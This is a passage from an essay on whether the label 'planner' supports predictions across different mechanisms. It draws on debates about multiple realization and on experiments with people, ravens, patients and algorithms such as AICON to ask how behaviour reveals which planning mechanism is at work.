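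Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), set a stricter standard for multiple realization. Two systems must differ in ways that matter to how they perform their shared function. Two makes of chip running the same route-planning program do not meet this standard. D* Lite and cached values do, because D* Lite computes distances from a map, while cached values are estimates learned from the rewards of past choices. The first premise therefore still holds for the mechanisms in the table at the end of the previous section, but many looser claims about the variety of planners would fail.

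One rule for grouping planners is to split a kind when we find two mechanisms behind it, and to lump two kinds together when we find only one. In *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), Carl Craver finds that this rule depends partly on people's interests, because they have to decide when two mechanisms are similar enough to count as the same. The two robots illustrate his point. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, in which multiple realizability is the mark of a well-chosen description, one that leaves out only physical differences that do not matter at its level. But a difference that doesn't matter to the robots' path can matter a great deal to their running costs, so it makes sense to decide what we want to predict before we lump or split.

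#### Why would different mechanisms agree?

A planner's behaviour almost certainly comes from its mechanism. Kim makes the stronger claim that each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of its physical realization, because otherwise new powers would appear at the higher level with nothing below to account for them. Fodor's diagram is compatible with this, since each lower-level connection runs through a particular mechanism.

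The diagram doesn't explain why so many different connections should yield one generalization. Fodor took this up in *Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997), a reply to Kim. In a passage that *Emergence Explained* quotes, he points out that geologists can generalize about mountains even though mountains consist of all sorts of material. He admits that he doesn't know why such regularities exist at all.

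Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, distinguishes two readings of Fodor's position. On the first, the laws of economics or psychology are additional facts that physics does not determine. Loewer thinks this is Fodor's view and finds it immensely implausible. On the second, physics determines everything, and these sciences describe some of the resulting patterns in their own vocabulary. A biologist can then have good evidence for Mendel's laws of inheritance without knowing how physics makes them true. We could collect evidence about planners in the same way, provided that the sample includes several types of planner, just as records of both jadeite and nephrite would have supported "jade is green". But if we don't know why the planners in the sample behave alike, we have little idea whether a new type will behave the same way.

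Block offers the explanation that Fodor could not. He argues that laws of nature limit the ways of building something that does a given job. He calls this the "Disney Principle" because teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, but a real thing that thinks needs more structure than a teacup. Because of these limits, evolution, learning and deliberate design push very different things towards the same features. Eyes, for example, have evolved more than once, and each had to carry light to a sensitive surface without scrambling the information in it. Only some materials are transparent enough for that.

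So the second premise is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Each eye works because of its own structure, but all eyes have something in common because they have to do the same job. This lets us predict something about an eye that no one has dissected yet.

#### Which features carry over?

Block uses this to reject the premise that a finding about one mechanism tells us nothing about another. He divides the features of a psychological state into "D properties", which come from design or selection working within the limits nature sets, and "realization properties", which are peculiar to one way of building the system.

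His best example of a D property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Someone who enjoys an unfamiliar fruit will probably try another that resembles it, and is less likely to try one that doesn't. Shepard found that the probability of responding to a new item in the same way as to an old one falls off roughly as

*e*^(−*kd*)

where *d* is how different the two items seem and *k* is a positive constant. If one step of difference halves the probability, two steps cut it to a quarter and three to an eighth. The curve fits pigeons judging colours and people judging Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build the same curve into a creature, given a few simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. Block therefore expects it in the next evolved animal that anyone tests, and even in an all-purpose artificial creature.

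Realization properties are much less orderly. During the Second World War, dentists in the US Air Force found that pilots in unpressurized aircraft felt pain from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. People who have lost a hand may feel a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek, because the brain areas that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are next to each other. Neither effect is useful, and we would not expect either in a creature whose brain had a different layout.

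Planners have features of both sorts. In the six-state problem from the previous section, look-ahead search, the successor representation and cached values all led to state 1 before anything changed, because all three methods choose it given enough experience with the rewards. After the links changed, only look-ahead search chose correctly. Someone who had tested two of the three could have predicted the third's original choice, but not its response to the new links. Kim's third premise is false for the first prediction but close to true for the second.

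Block concludes that kinds are relative and graded. The same label can be a good basis for predicting one feature and a poor basis for another, with many cases in between. He applies this even to jade. Jadeite and nephrite look alike, and there may be a limited number of ways to make a stone that looks like that, so a finding about one is at least weak evidence about the other.

Block admits that this kind of reasoning is easy to abuse. A woman with a sprained ankle and a bear behind her would do better to ignore the ankle, so pain doesn't always need to be distracting, even though a creature that attends to its pain is more likely to deal with the cause. Claims about what every planner must have can go wrong just as easily. D* Lite repairs routes with little computation and sets no subgoals, so the fact that subgoals reduce the number of routes to compare doesn't show that every efficient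 route planner must set them.

#### Is the label worse off than the list?

Fodor would resist the fourth premise. He accepts as laws that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates and that friction produces heat, but he doubts it is a law that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. Combining laws with "or" need not give another law, so a functional label could appear in laws even when the list of mechanisms covering the same cases does not. Kim replies that this identifies the difficulty without resolving it. If the label and the list apply to the same things as a matter of natural necessity, Fodor must explain why only the label can appear in laws.

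Block reports that Fodor, in a 1997 paper, added a distinction between closed and open lists. The list for jade is closed, because nothing except jadeite and nephrite could be jade. The list for pain is open, because a silicon creature might feel pain, even if no such creature exists. The list for "planner" is open too, since someone may invent a new planning algorithm next year. Block thinks this openness helps Kim, because a list that includes unknown mechanisms seems an even worse guide to the next case. He seems to be right about planners, since no sample can include an algorithm that nobody has invented yet.

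But even if we grant that the label and the list support predictions equally well, both are a good basis for predicting some features and a bad one for others. Kim's conclusion then holds only for the features that vary with the mechanism. Kim leaves room for a narrower label, because he thinks people's brains are probably alike enough for psychologists to generalize about people. How twenty taxi drivers respond to a closed street is reasonable evidence of how another driver would respond, but much weaker evidence of how a robot would.

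### Functional analysis and mechanism

Psychologists usually offer something more detailed than a single word such as "planner". They explain a complex capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones, which together amount to the whole when exercised in the right order. Robert Cummins described this method in *Functional Analysis* (1975). On an assembly line, for example, each worker does something simple, and the result is a finished car. A functional analysis of the driver's rerouting might have four steps: recognise that the bridge is closed, recall other crossings, estimate the length of each route, and take the shortest.

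If the analysis is right, it supports predictions that the word "replanning" does not. The driver will never choose a crossing she has not heard of. If she consistently underestimates distances along the river, she will pick detours that are too long.

Philosophers disagree about whether such an analysis is a complete explanation. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011) that it is a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full explanation when researchers fill in the missing structure. One reason to agree with them is that several analyses can fit the same behaviour. D* Lite would produce the driver's detour without retrieving a list of crossings, so researchers have to find out which steps actually take place.

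In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011), Daniel Weiskopf argues that the components of a good functional model need not correspond to separate parts of the brain. A single component might be spread over many regions, or one region might contribute to several components. The model can still explain a capacity if it captures how the system really works and how its behaviour would change under different conditions. On this view, the four-step analysis could be a proper explanation of the driver's detours even if nobody found a region that estimates distances.

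Weiskopf's position seems good enough for predictions within a single task, because we can test the four steps by changing what the driver knows about crossings and distances. Predicting transfer between tasks is harder. Suppose the analyses of rerouting and of repairing a program both include the step "compare the alternatives". The two diagrams would look the same whether one part of the brain made both comparisons or two separate parts made one each. To predict transfer, we need to know which it is, and this is part of the structure that Piccinini and Craver want filled in. We don't need all of that structure; the chemistry of the nerve cells, for example, could remain unknown.

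### A working test

The label "planner" is enough to predict that a new system will have some feature if the feature follows from the task and the limits on any system that performs it, or if one common cause gave the feature to everything the label covers. Otherwise we need to know something about the mechanism. The label does not by itself support predictions about errors, speed, breakdown or transfer.

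Some predictions follow from the task itself. Suppose a driver crosses a bridge on the days it is open and takes a detour on the days it is closed, always turning off before she can see the river. Something that differs between those days must reach her before the turn, such as a radio bulletin, a road sign, or just the date if the closures follow a timetable. The same is true of a robot or a computer program, because without such information only luck could match the turns to the state of the bridge. We can therefore predict, without testing any planner, that all of them will begin to make mistakes if we cut off every source of this information.

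A common cause can support more surprising predictions. Suppose several satnavs use the same out-of-date map, which still shows a bridge that the city has demolished. One repairs its routes and another searches from scratch, but both will direct drivers to the missing bridge when it appears to be on the shortest route. We can expect the same mistake from a third satnav with that map, whatever algorithm it uses. Ruth Millikan has argued that the members of many scientific kinds are similar because they share a history. She also considers labels without a shared history, arguing in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that if psychological terms name functional properties with many realizations, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology have to be different sciences. The label "planner" lacks the kind of common cause that the map provides for the satnavs, because some planners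 evolved, engineers designed others, and still others learned by trial and error.

Without a cause that the mechanisms share, the label "general planning skill" is not enough to predict errors. Look-ahead search and the successor representation both adapted when rewards changed, but only look-ahead search adapted when the links between states changed.

Planners can differ just as much in speed. If the route had twenty junctions instead of ten, a driver who compares every sequence of turns would have to consider about 3.5 billion sequences instead of 59,049. A driver with cached values compares three stored numbers at each junction, however long the route is. Both methods may work well on short trips, but only the driver who compares whole sequences will take much longer to choose her first turn as trips get longer. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* discusses a philosophical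 debate about whether speed and resistance to damage are evidence of how human thought is organized or only of how it is implemented. Either way, we can't predict these features from the word "planner" alone.

The six-state problem can also show what happens when something breaks. State 5 pays 10 and state 6 pays 1, as they did at the start, and each agent loses the number it has stored for state 5, so that the entry reads 0. For the successor representation, the value of state 1 falls at once:

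*V*(1) = 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

Its value for state 2 is still 1, so it chooses state 2 and earns 1. The agent with cached values has a separate value for choosing state 1, which is still 10, so it makes the same choice as before and earns 10.

Soar and AlphaZero are both planners, but they differ in how improvements transfer between tasks. A better way of breaking ties would help Soar in many tasks, while more chess training would not improve AlphaZero's shogi.

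## Can behaviour show which mechanism produced a plan?

We can't predict how a system will fail or whether its skill will transfer just from knowing that it is a planner, so we often need to know its mechanism. Engineers can read a program's code, but psychologists and biologists usually have to start from behaviour, and quite different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour.

Behaviour can still rule out a mechanism. This requires at least two candidate mechanisms, each described precisely enough to predict behaviour, and a situation in which their predictions differ. Success on a task that every candidate can solve doesn't distinguish between them, however difficult the task looks.

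### Changing rewards or changing links

The six-state problem included two such situations, a change in rewards and a change in links. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues tested people on both in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017).

In their first experiment, 58 participants each played twenty short games. In each game, participants first watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, until they knew which sequence led to the larger reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence. In eight games the rewards had switched places, in eight the links between the second and third pictures had switched, and in four nothing had changed. Finally, participants rated which of the two sequences' first pictures they preferred. They had not seen those pictures since the change, so they had to infer how it affected the reward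 each one led to.

Someone relying on cached values would keep the same preference after either change. Pure look-ahead search would adapt equally well to both changes, and a pure successor representation would adapt only to the new rewards. People's preferences matched none of these predictions, shifting after both changes but more after the change in rewards (*t*(57) = 2.89, *p* < 0.01). Momennejad and colleagues could reproduce this pattern with a mixture of look-ahead search and the successor representation. People also took longer to answer after the links had changed, as one would expect if they then did more look-ahead search, which is slow.

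Another possible explanation is that people use only look-ahead search but learn new rewards faster than new links. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes simulations of such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links.

Momennejad and colleagues included a condition in their second experiment that separates the two explanations. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle on a screen, choosing a door in the first room and another in the second, and collected a reward in the third. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the left door leads to a room with exits to rewards of 0 and 5, and the best reward behind the right door is 10. People learn to go right, and to take the 5 if they are in the left-hand room. The 0 is then changed to 20. People discover the change while starting from the left-hand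 room, and afterwards make one choice from the first room.

No link has changed, so a planner that is slow to learn links compares 20 on the left with 10 on the right and correctly goes left. A planner that uses a successor representation still expects going left to end at the 5, because it used to, so it compares 5 with 10 and goes right.

Momennejad and colleagues excluded 27 of their 115 recruits for not learning the original task. Among the rest, fewer people switched in this condition than after an ordinary change in rewards (*p* = 0.004), and the number who switched did not differ significantly from the number after a change in links (*p* = 0.58). The successor representation explains this pattern, but slow learning of links does not.

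The experiments therefore count against each of the three pure mechanisms, but they are much less informative about the mixture. People might look ahead when they choose and combine the result with their stored expectations, or they might replay remembered events during pauses and correct the expectations in advance. Either could explain why people partly adapted to the new links, though Momennejad and colleagues regard both as speculative.

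### Planning patterns without planning

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced another test in 2011, the two-step task, which became a popular way to separate planning from habit. Participants first choose between options A and B. Option A usually leads to second stage *a* and B to second stage *b*, but on 30% of trials this is reversed. Participants then choose again and either win a reward or get nothing. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.

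Total winnings are almost no guide to how someone plays this task. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a planner and an agent with cached values, each with its best settings. The planner won on 55.7% of trials and the other agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations of the task in which planning brought no advantage.

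The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant chooses A, ends up at *b* against the odds, and wins. An agent that caches the value of its first choice has now had a success with A, so it becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner attributes the success to *b* and notes that B is the better way to get there. If both second stages were worth 0.5 before the trial and the win raises *b* to 0.75, the planner calculates:

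value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It therefore leans towards B. Researchers looked for this pattern across many trials and took it as a sign of planning.

Akam and colleagues wanted a version of the task for animals, which tend to give up on complicated strategies that bring little benefit. They raised the chance of the usual transition to 80% and left only one option at each second stage. One second stage gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped every fifty trials. Planning now had a clear advantage, earning a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for using cached values.

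The new version also made it easier for an agent to produce the planning pattern without planning. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that learned what to do next from where the last trial had ended and whether it was a win or a loss. In effect, it learned four rules: after a win at *a* or a loss at *b*, choose A; after a win at *b* or a loss at *a*, choose B. The table shows which option each agent is more likely to choose next after choosing A.

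| Result of choosing A | Cached values | Planner | Four fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual transition to *a*, win | A | A | A |
| Usual transition to *a*, no win | B | B | B |
| Rare transition to *b*, win | A | B | B |
| Rare transition to *b*, no win | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical, even though the agent with fixed rules never considers where A or B will lead. Researchers can distinguish it from a planner by looking at earlier trials. A planner's estimates build up over several trials, so a win three trials ago still has some influence on its choice, whereas the four rules depend only on the last trial.

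A second agent passes this test too. It uses its whole record of wins and losses to estimate which second stage is currently better, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if it is probably *a* and B if it is probably *b*. Older trials affect its choices much as they affect the planner's, and it wins about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell this agent from the planner by fitting a model of each to the choices and comparing the fits. But they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent. A person typically does about 200 trials, may mix strategies, and won't match any of the models exactly.

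Akam and colleagues found that, in the simplified task, even ordinary cached values produced the planning pattern under the simplest analysis, which measures only how often an agent repeats its last choice. An agent that already strongly prefers the better option usually chooses it, and will probably choose it again whatever happens. The better option also leads more often to a win after the usual transition, or to a loss after a rare one. A planner would repeat its choice after these two results, so they appear to cause the repetition. The false sign of planning disappeared when Akam and colleagues took into account whether each choice had been the better one.

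The earlier studies of people were not necessarily wrong, because the participants had been told how the task worked, and 200 trials are probably too few to discover the regularity that the fixed rules depend on. There is more doubt about animals, which may practise for thousands of trials, and about people after long training. A commuter may start by comparing routes and end up with two habits, taking the main road at quiet times and side streets in the rush hour. Her choices would look equally sensible before and after the change.

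Akam and colleagues suggested switching the links from time to time, so that A usually leads to *b* and B to *a*. After a win at *a*, a planner that has noticed the switch chooses B, while an agent with the old rules chooses A and usually ends up at the wrong stage. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later version of the task that includes such reversals, partly to stop habits of this kind from working. A fixed rule could still succeed, but only if it responded to the combination of where the wins have come from and where each option has been leading. Such a rule is much harder to learn, so good performance after reversals is better evidence of planning, though not proof.

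### What did the ravens know?

Researchers cannot explain a task to an animal or ask it for a report afterwards. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested whether ravens can plan in more than one domain. Ravens hide food and return for it later, and some biologists suspected that apparent planning in such birds was only an adaptation for hiding food. Kabadayi and Osvath therefore used two tasks that ravens do not normally face, using a tool and bartering with a person.

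In the tool task, each bird first learned that a particular stone would release food from a box and that certain other objects would not. The next day, it saw the box with food inside but had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, an experimenter offered it a tray with the stone and three useless objects. The bird had access to the box again fifteen minutes after choosing. In the bartering task, a token that a person would exchange for food replaced the stone. Five ravens took part, four in each task.

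| Experiment | Tool | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fifteen-minute wait | Chose and used the stone in 78.6% of trials | Chose 143 of 144 tokens and exchanged 77.6% of them |
| 2. Seventeen-hour wait | Succeeded in 88.8% of trials | Succeeded in 95.8% of trials |
| 3. Fifteen-minute wait, with a small piece of food also on the tray | Chose the stone in 73.8% of trials | Chose the token in 73.2% of trials |
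| 4. Food on the tray, but no wait | Chose and used the stone in every trial | Chose and used the token in every trial |

(One raven worked out how to open the box without the stone in her ninth trial, so the experimenters had to leave her out of the later tool tests.)

Kabadayi and Osvath gave two reasons for thinking that these choices were plans. First, every bird chose the right object in its first trial of each task, eight first trials in all, before it could have formed a habit. Second, across the third and fourth experiments, the ravens chose the stone more often when they could use it at once. This suggested that they took the delay into account, because if they simply liked the stone, they should have chosen it equally often in both experiments.

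Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tried to reproduce these results with a learning model that cannot imagine the future at all. It keeps two kinds of number. One is the value *v* of responding to a thing in a certain way, such as taking a stone. The other is the value *w* of the thing itself. After an animal meets a stimulus *S*, responds with behaviour *B* and then encounters *S*′, both numbers change:

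Δ*v*(*S*, *B*) = α[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*, *B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = α[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

Here *u* is an inborn value, such as that of food, and α is the learning rate. Lind set α to 0.2 and gave the good food a value of 6. Suppose that the stone and the box start with *w* = 0, and ignore the small cost the model assigns to each action. The first time a raven gets food from the box, *w* for the box rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time the raven takes the stone, it arrives at the box, which is now worth 1.2, so *w* for the stone rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With more training, value keeps passing from the food to the box and from the box to the stone, and taking the stone becomes valuable too.

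This model can also produce self-control. Lind gave the small piece of food a value of 2. If the value of taking the stone eventually gets close to 6, and the food and the stone are the only two options, his rule for turning values into choices selects the stone about 98% of the time.

Lind ran the model through the training and tests with 500 simulated animals. The simulated ravens chose the right object well above chance from the start of the tests, because training had raised its value and lowered that of the useless objects. Real ravens had at least eight practice trials with the stone and 35 with the token. By their first test trials, they had therefore practised a good deal with the right object, but had not yet practised choosing it for later.

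Lind's model also did better in the fourth experiment than in the third. In the third, picking up the stone led to food only after the wait, while in the fourth it led to food immediately every time. This greatly weakens Kabadayi and Osvath's second argument as well. The difference between the experiments is evidence against a fixed liking for the stone, but Lind's model predicts it without representing how far off the reward is.

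The model did not match the ravens exactly. It chose the stone less often, and its performance with tokens fell less in the third experiment. Lind also simulated an earlier study of orangutans and bonobos that saved tools for later. The model reproduced their lower overall success, which Lind attributes to less training, but it did badly on a test in which two new apes brought back the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials. A simpler model without *w* failed altogether, learning to take the small piece of food because taking the stone never brought an immediate reward.

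Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf questioned the raven findings in 2017, before Lind's paper, and Lind counts them among the critics who attributed the ravens' behaviour to associative learning. Osvath and Kabadayi replied in 2018. By their definition, which Lind quotes, an animal plans flexibly if it chooses with a view to a future it cannot currently sense, in an area where it has no inborn tendency to behave that way. Lind points out that his model satisfies this definition, but this shows very little about mechanism because the definition doesn't specify how the animal makes its decision. Ravens may well plan flexibly in this sense without being able to imagine a future event.

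Lind concludes only that these studies cannot rule out associative learning. He doesn't show that ravens learned in this way, and a bird that pictured the box would also have chosen the stone. He recommends tests without rewards, so that animals cannot learn the answer during the test, and mentions experiments that change the value of an outcome. In the standard version, which Akam and colleagues describe, an animal learns to press one lever for one food and a second lever for another. The experimenters then make one food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and let the animal press the levers without giving it any food. If the animal anticipates which food each lever brings, it avoids the lever for the unattractive food.

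The same method could work with ravens. Experimenters could make them dislike the food in the box, away from the box and the stones, and then offer the tray once with the stone and a small piece of a different food. In Lind's model, the value of taking the stone changes only when the bird takes one and experiences the result, so the bird would still take the stone. A raven that anticipated getting the disliked food would leave the stone and eat the food on the tray. A raven with a successor representation would also leave the stone, so distinguishing these two would require a further test that changes which actions lead to which outcomes, perhaps by changing which object opens the box.

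### Predicting which problems are hard

If two mechanisms would make different problems hard, the problems a person struggles with are also evidence about which one they are using. *No Plan, Yet Human* (Migacev, Mengers and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the Tower of London, a puzzle that clinicians use to assess planning. The puzzle has three beads of different colours and three pegs, which hold up to one, two and three beads. The player tries to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

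The candidate mechanism was AICON (Active InterCONnect), a system developed to control robots that handle objects. It keeps estimates of where the beads are, which beads are free to move, and which places can receive one. It also measures how far the board is from the target, a quantity called *g*. For each possible move, it calculates a gradient, which indicates how strongly the move would reduce *g*. It then follows the steepest gradient, without searching through future positions.

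Subgoals arise because a move can affect *g* in more than one way. Write *x* for the state of the board, *m* for which beads are free to move, and *a* for the move. Moving a bead straight to its target place affects *g* along a short path:

(∂*g*/∂*x*) · (∂*x*/∂*a*)

If a blue bead is sitting on top of the yellow one, this path is no use for yellow, because yellow can't move. But there is a longer path. Moving blue would free yellow, and freeing yellow would allow it to go to its place:

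(∂*g*/∂*x*) · (∂*x*/∂*m*) · (∂*m*/∂*x*) · (∂*x*/∂*a*)

When that path has the steepest gradient, AICON moves the blue bead. This frees the yellow bead to take the short path to its target on the next step. An observer would say that AICON had set the subgoal of clearing the yellow bead. The General Problem Solver would have reached the same subgoal by finding that a move's conditions were not met. AICON uses only the current board and the strengths of these connections, without a list of goals.

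Longer chains give weaker signals. If each factor were 0.5, the short path would have strength 0.25 and the longer one 0.0625. AICON therefore does worse on problems that need a lot of preparation, and it does worst when achieving one subgoal gets in the way of another. The robotics researchers who introduced it had already noticed that people with Parkinson's disease have similar difficulties. Migacev and colleagues set out to test that resemblance.

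They used existing results on 24 problems from 155 healthy people, 51 patients with Parkinson's disease, 29 with mild cognitive impairment and 60 who had had a stroke. For each group, they ranked the problems by how many people solved them and, separately, by how many unnecessary moves people made. They compared these rankings with AICON's using Kendall's τ. This is the share of problem pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twenty-four problems make 276 pairs, so if two rankings agreed on 207 pairs and disagreed on 69, τ would be (207 − 69)/276 = 0.5.

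AICON has two adjustable settings. To avoid testing it on the problems used to tune it, Migacev and colleagues chose the settings using 22 problems, then checked whether AICON put the remaining two in the right order. They repeated this for 120 different pairs and averaged the results.

AICON's rival was breadth-first search, which examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on. Its better version searched from the start and the target at once, and measured difficulty by the number of positions examined before the two searches met. For healthy people, this version matched the ranking at least as well as AICON did, but the difference was not statistically significant. AICON did better for all three patient groups, most clearly for the unnecessary moves of people with Parkinson's. Its advantage was significant for Parkinson's and stroke, but not for mild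 cognitive impairment.

Migacev and colleagues conclude that people shift towards reacting, as AICON does, when their capacity to plan declines. The result deserves some weight because the resemblance to Parkinson's had been recorded before they ran the comparison, and AICON's designers had not built it to imitate people. But τ measures only the order of difficulty, so a model can rank the problems correctly and still solve them by moves that no patient would make. The rankings also combine everyone in a group, so they may not describe any one person. The comparison used only 24 problems, all from a single dataset. All the models separated easy problems from hard ones, so only comparisons between problems of similar difficulty could distinguish the models, and none of those was significant on its own.

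A more serious limitation is the choice of breadth-first search as AICON's rival. Migacev and colleagues mention earlier work in which breadth-first search described healthy people poorly, and planners that adjust how far they look ahead described them best. Patients may still look ahead, but by fewer moves than healthy people. They would then also struggle with problems that need long preparation. The comparison doesn't show whether a planner of this kind would have matched patients better than AICON, so it doesn't count against look-ahead in general.

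A stronger test would record individual patients' first moves in positions where AICON and a planner that looks only two moves ahead would move differently. If the patients regularly made AICON's move, that would be good evidence that they react to the current board, at least in this puzzle. It would not show whether the same mechanism guides them when they plan a journey or a meal.

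## Do people who plan well on one task plan well on others?

The Tower of London, the bead puzzle on which Migacev and colleagues compared AICON with patients, is probably the most widely used test of planning. When someone scores low, clinicians usually suspect that the person plans poorly in general. That suspicion is justified only if people who do well on the puzzle also tend to do well on other planning tasks. Psychologists have tested this by giving the same people several planning tests and comparing their scores.

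### The two towers

Most comparisons pair the Tower of London with an older puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs of equal height, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In the Tower of London, the pegs' different heights limit the moves instead. Psychologists long regarded the two puzzles as equivalent, as Sheehan (2015) explains in *A Tale of Two Towers*.

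People who score well on one of the two planning tests tend to score well on the other, but the relation is not close. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicted the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean there was no such relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Humes and colleagues (1997) found only a modest correlation, and Welsh and colleagues (1999) found 0.37. The lowest correlation in Sheehan's review, 0.27, comes from a study of 85 students, *Working memory, inhibition, and fluid intelligence as predictors of performance* (Zook, Davalos and colleagues, 2004), and leaves 93% of the variation unexplained. The highest, 0.66, comes from a study that gave the two tests in a more similar way, and still leaves 56% unexplained.

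### How unreliable tests hide a correlation

Some of the unexplained variation comes from the tests themselves. A score reflects luck and lapses of attention as well as ability. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. When tests are unreliable, their scores correlate weakly even if the abilities behind them are identical:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

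*Assessing Planning Ability Across the Adult Life Span* (Unterrainer, Rahm and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original Tower of London has only 12 problems and that Humes and colleagues put its reliability at 0.25. If it were paired with a version of the Tower of Hanoi that had a reliability of 0.77, we should expect a correlation of only √(0.25 × 0.77), or about 0.44, even if both puzzles measured exactly the same ability. A modest correlation with the original test is therefore weak evidence that the puzzles require different abilities.

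Psychologists later built better versions of both. A 30-problem Tower of London reached a reliability of 0.79. For the Tower of Hanoi, Welsh and Huizinga (2001), in *The development and preliminary validation of the Tower of Hanoi-Revised*, gave 60 problems to 81 students and kept the 22 problems that agreed best with the students' total scores. They then gave this new test and a revised Tower of London to another 50 people. The new test had a reliability of 0.77, and the two towers correlated at 0.53. If the revised Tower of London had the reliability of 0.79 found earlier, we can estimate the correlation without the noise:

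0.53 / √(0.77 × 0.79) ≈ 0.68

The corrected correlation is higher than most of the uncorrected figures, though it still leaves more than half of the variation unshared. With 50 people, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, or roughly 0.4 to 0.9 after the same correction, so the true relation could be anything from moderate to very close.

Psychologists may have changed what the tests measure when they made them more reliable. Going from 12 problems to 30 of the same quality would normally raise a reliability of 0.25 only to about 0.45, so most of the improvement must have come from choosing better problems. Choosing problems whose scores correlate makes a test more consistent, but possibly narrower. Unterrainer and colleagues also mention that people may still be working out a strategy in the first few problems and mostly apply it in later ones.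 A short test therefore depends more on how quickly someone finds a strategy, which may not be the same ability as using one well.

Reliability is no longer such an obstacle for the Tower of London. Unterrainer and colleagues gave a 24-problem version to 7,703 people aged 40 to 80 in and around Mainz, Germany, and found reliabilities above 0.70 for the number of problems solved. Researchers also often report how long people think before moving, but Schumacher, Rahm and colleagues (2025) point out in *A novel index to measure pre‐planning in the Tower of London task* that these times are less consistent when people retake the test.

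Low correlations between tests with the same label are not always due to measurement noise. Snijder et al. (2022) studied several tests of cognitive control, the ability to keep to a goal despite distractions or habits. The tests looked unreliable by the usual statistics, but a more detailed statistical model showed good to excellent reliability in almost all of them. The correlations between different tests still remained low. The study did not include planning tests.

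The evidence is thinner for planning tests that look less alike than the two towers. Kafer and Hunter (1997), in *On testing the face validity of planning/problem-solving tasks in a normal population*, gave 130 adults the Tower of London and three other tests that psychologists use for planning or problem solving. These three involved dividing time between six tasks, identifying an object by asking yes-or-no questions, and copying a complicated drawing. Kafer and Hunter tried three statistical models that related the scores to an underlying planning ability, but none was adequate. This could mean that the four tests do not measure one ability, but unreliable Tower of London scores could have had the same effect.

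### What do good scores have in common?

Even if scores on the two tower tasks were highly correlated, planning might not be the reason. Zook and colleagues also measured working memory (holding information in mind while using it), inhibition (holding back a tempting response) and fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems). All three helped to predict scores on the Tower of Hanoi, but only fluid intelligence helped to predict scores on the Tower of London. The overlap between the tasks may therefore come from fluid intelligence, which people also use for many problems that involve little planning.

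A five-disc version of the Tower of London gave a different result. In *Visuo-spatial and verbal working memory in the five-disc Tower of Hanoi task*, Gilhooly, Wynn and colleagues gave sixty adults twenty problems from this version, although the title names the Tower of Hanoi. According to *Visuospatial and verbal working memory in the five disc Tower of London*, which describes the same research, performance correlated with memory for shapes and positions but not with memory for words. The extra discs may give people more positions to remember. If so, two tests called "Tower of London" can depend on different abilities.

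Among young children, even persistence may affect scores. Sheehan gave both towers to 29 preschoolers and made the rules and procedures as similar as possible. Their scores on the two puzzles correlated strongly, but the strength of the correlation depended on whether the children had given up early. The children who gave up also differed from the rest in sustained attention. Children who keep going will do better on both puzzles whether or not they use the same planning process to solve them.

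### Chess players

Chess players are a natural group to test because choosing a good move often means imagining several moves and replies. In *Planning abilities and chess* (2006), Josef Unterrainer and colleagues compared 25 chess players with 25 other people on the Tower of London. The chess players did better, especially on the harder problems, but took longer. The groups did not differ in fluid intelligence or working memory, according to the newsletter #SciComm from the Frozen North. Either may still explain the result, though, because a study of this size would miss a medium-sized difference more often than not.

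The team returned to the question in 2011 with *Revising Superior Planning Performance in Chess Players*. This time they limited how long people could think, and the chess players did no better than anyone else. Their earlier advantage may therefore have come from a willingness to keep thinking. Or chess players may look ahead better but have had too little time to show it. The two studies together are poor evidence that chess gives people a better planning mechanism, since such a mechanism should help at least somewhat when time is short.

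A later study found a large difference with much stronger players. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, tested 25 Argentine players, including seven grandmasters, and 25 psychology students of similar age. Each person had five problems. The players solved 97.6% of them and the students 72.0%, which amounts to 3 failures in 125 attempts for the players and 35 in 125 for the students.

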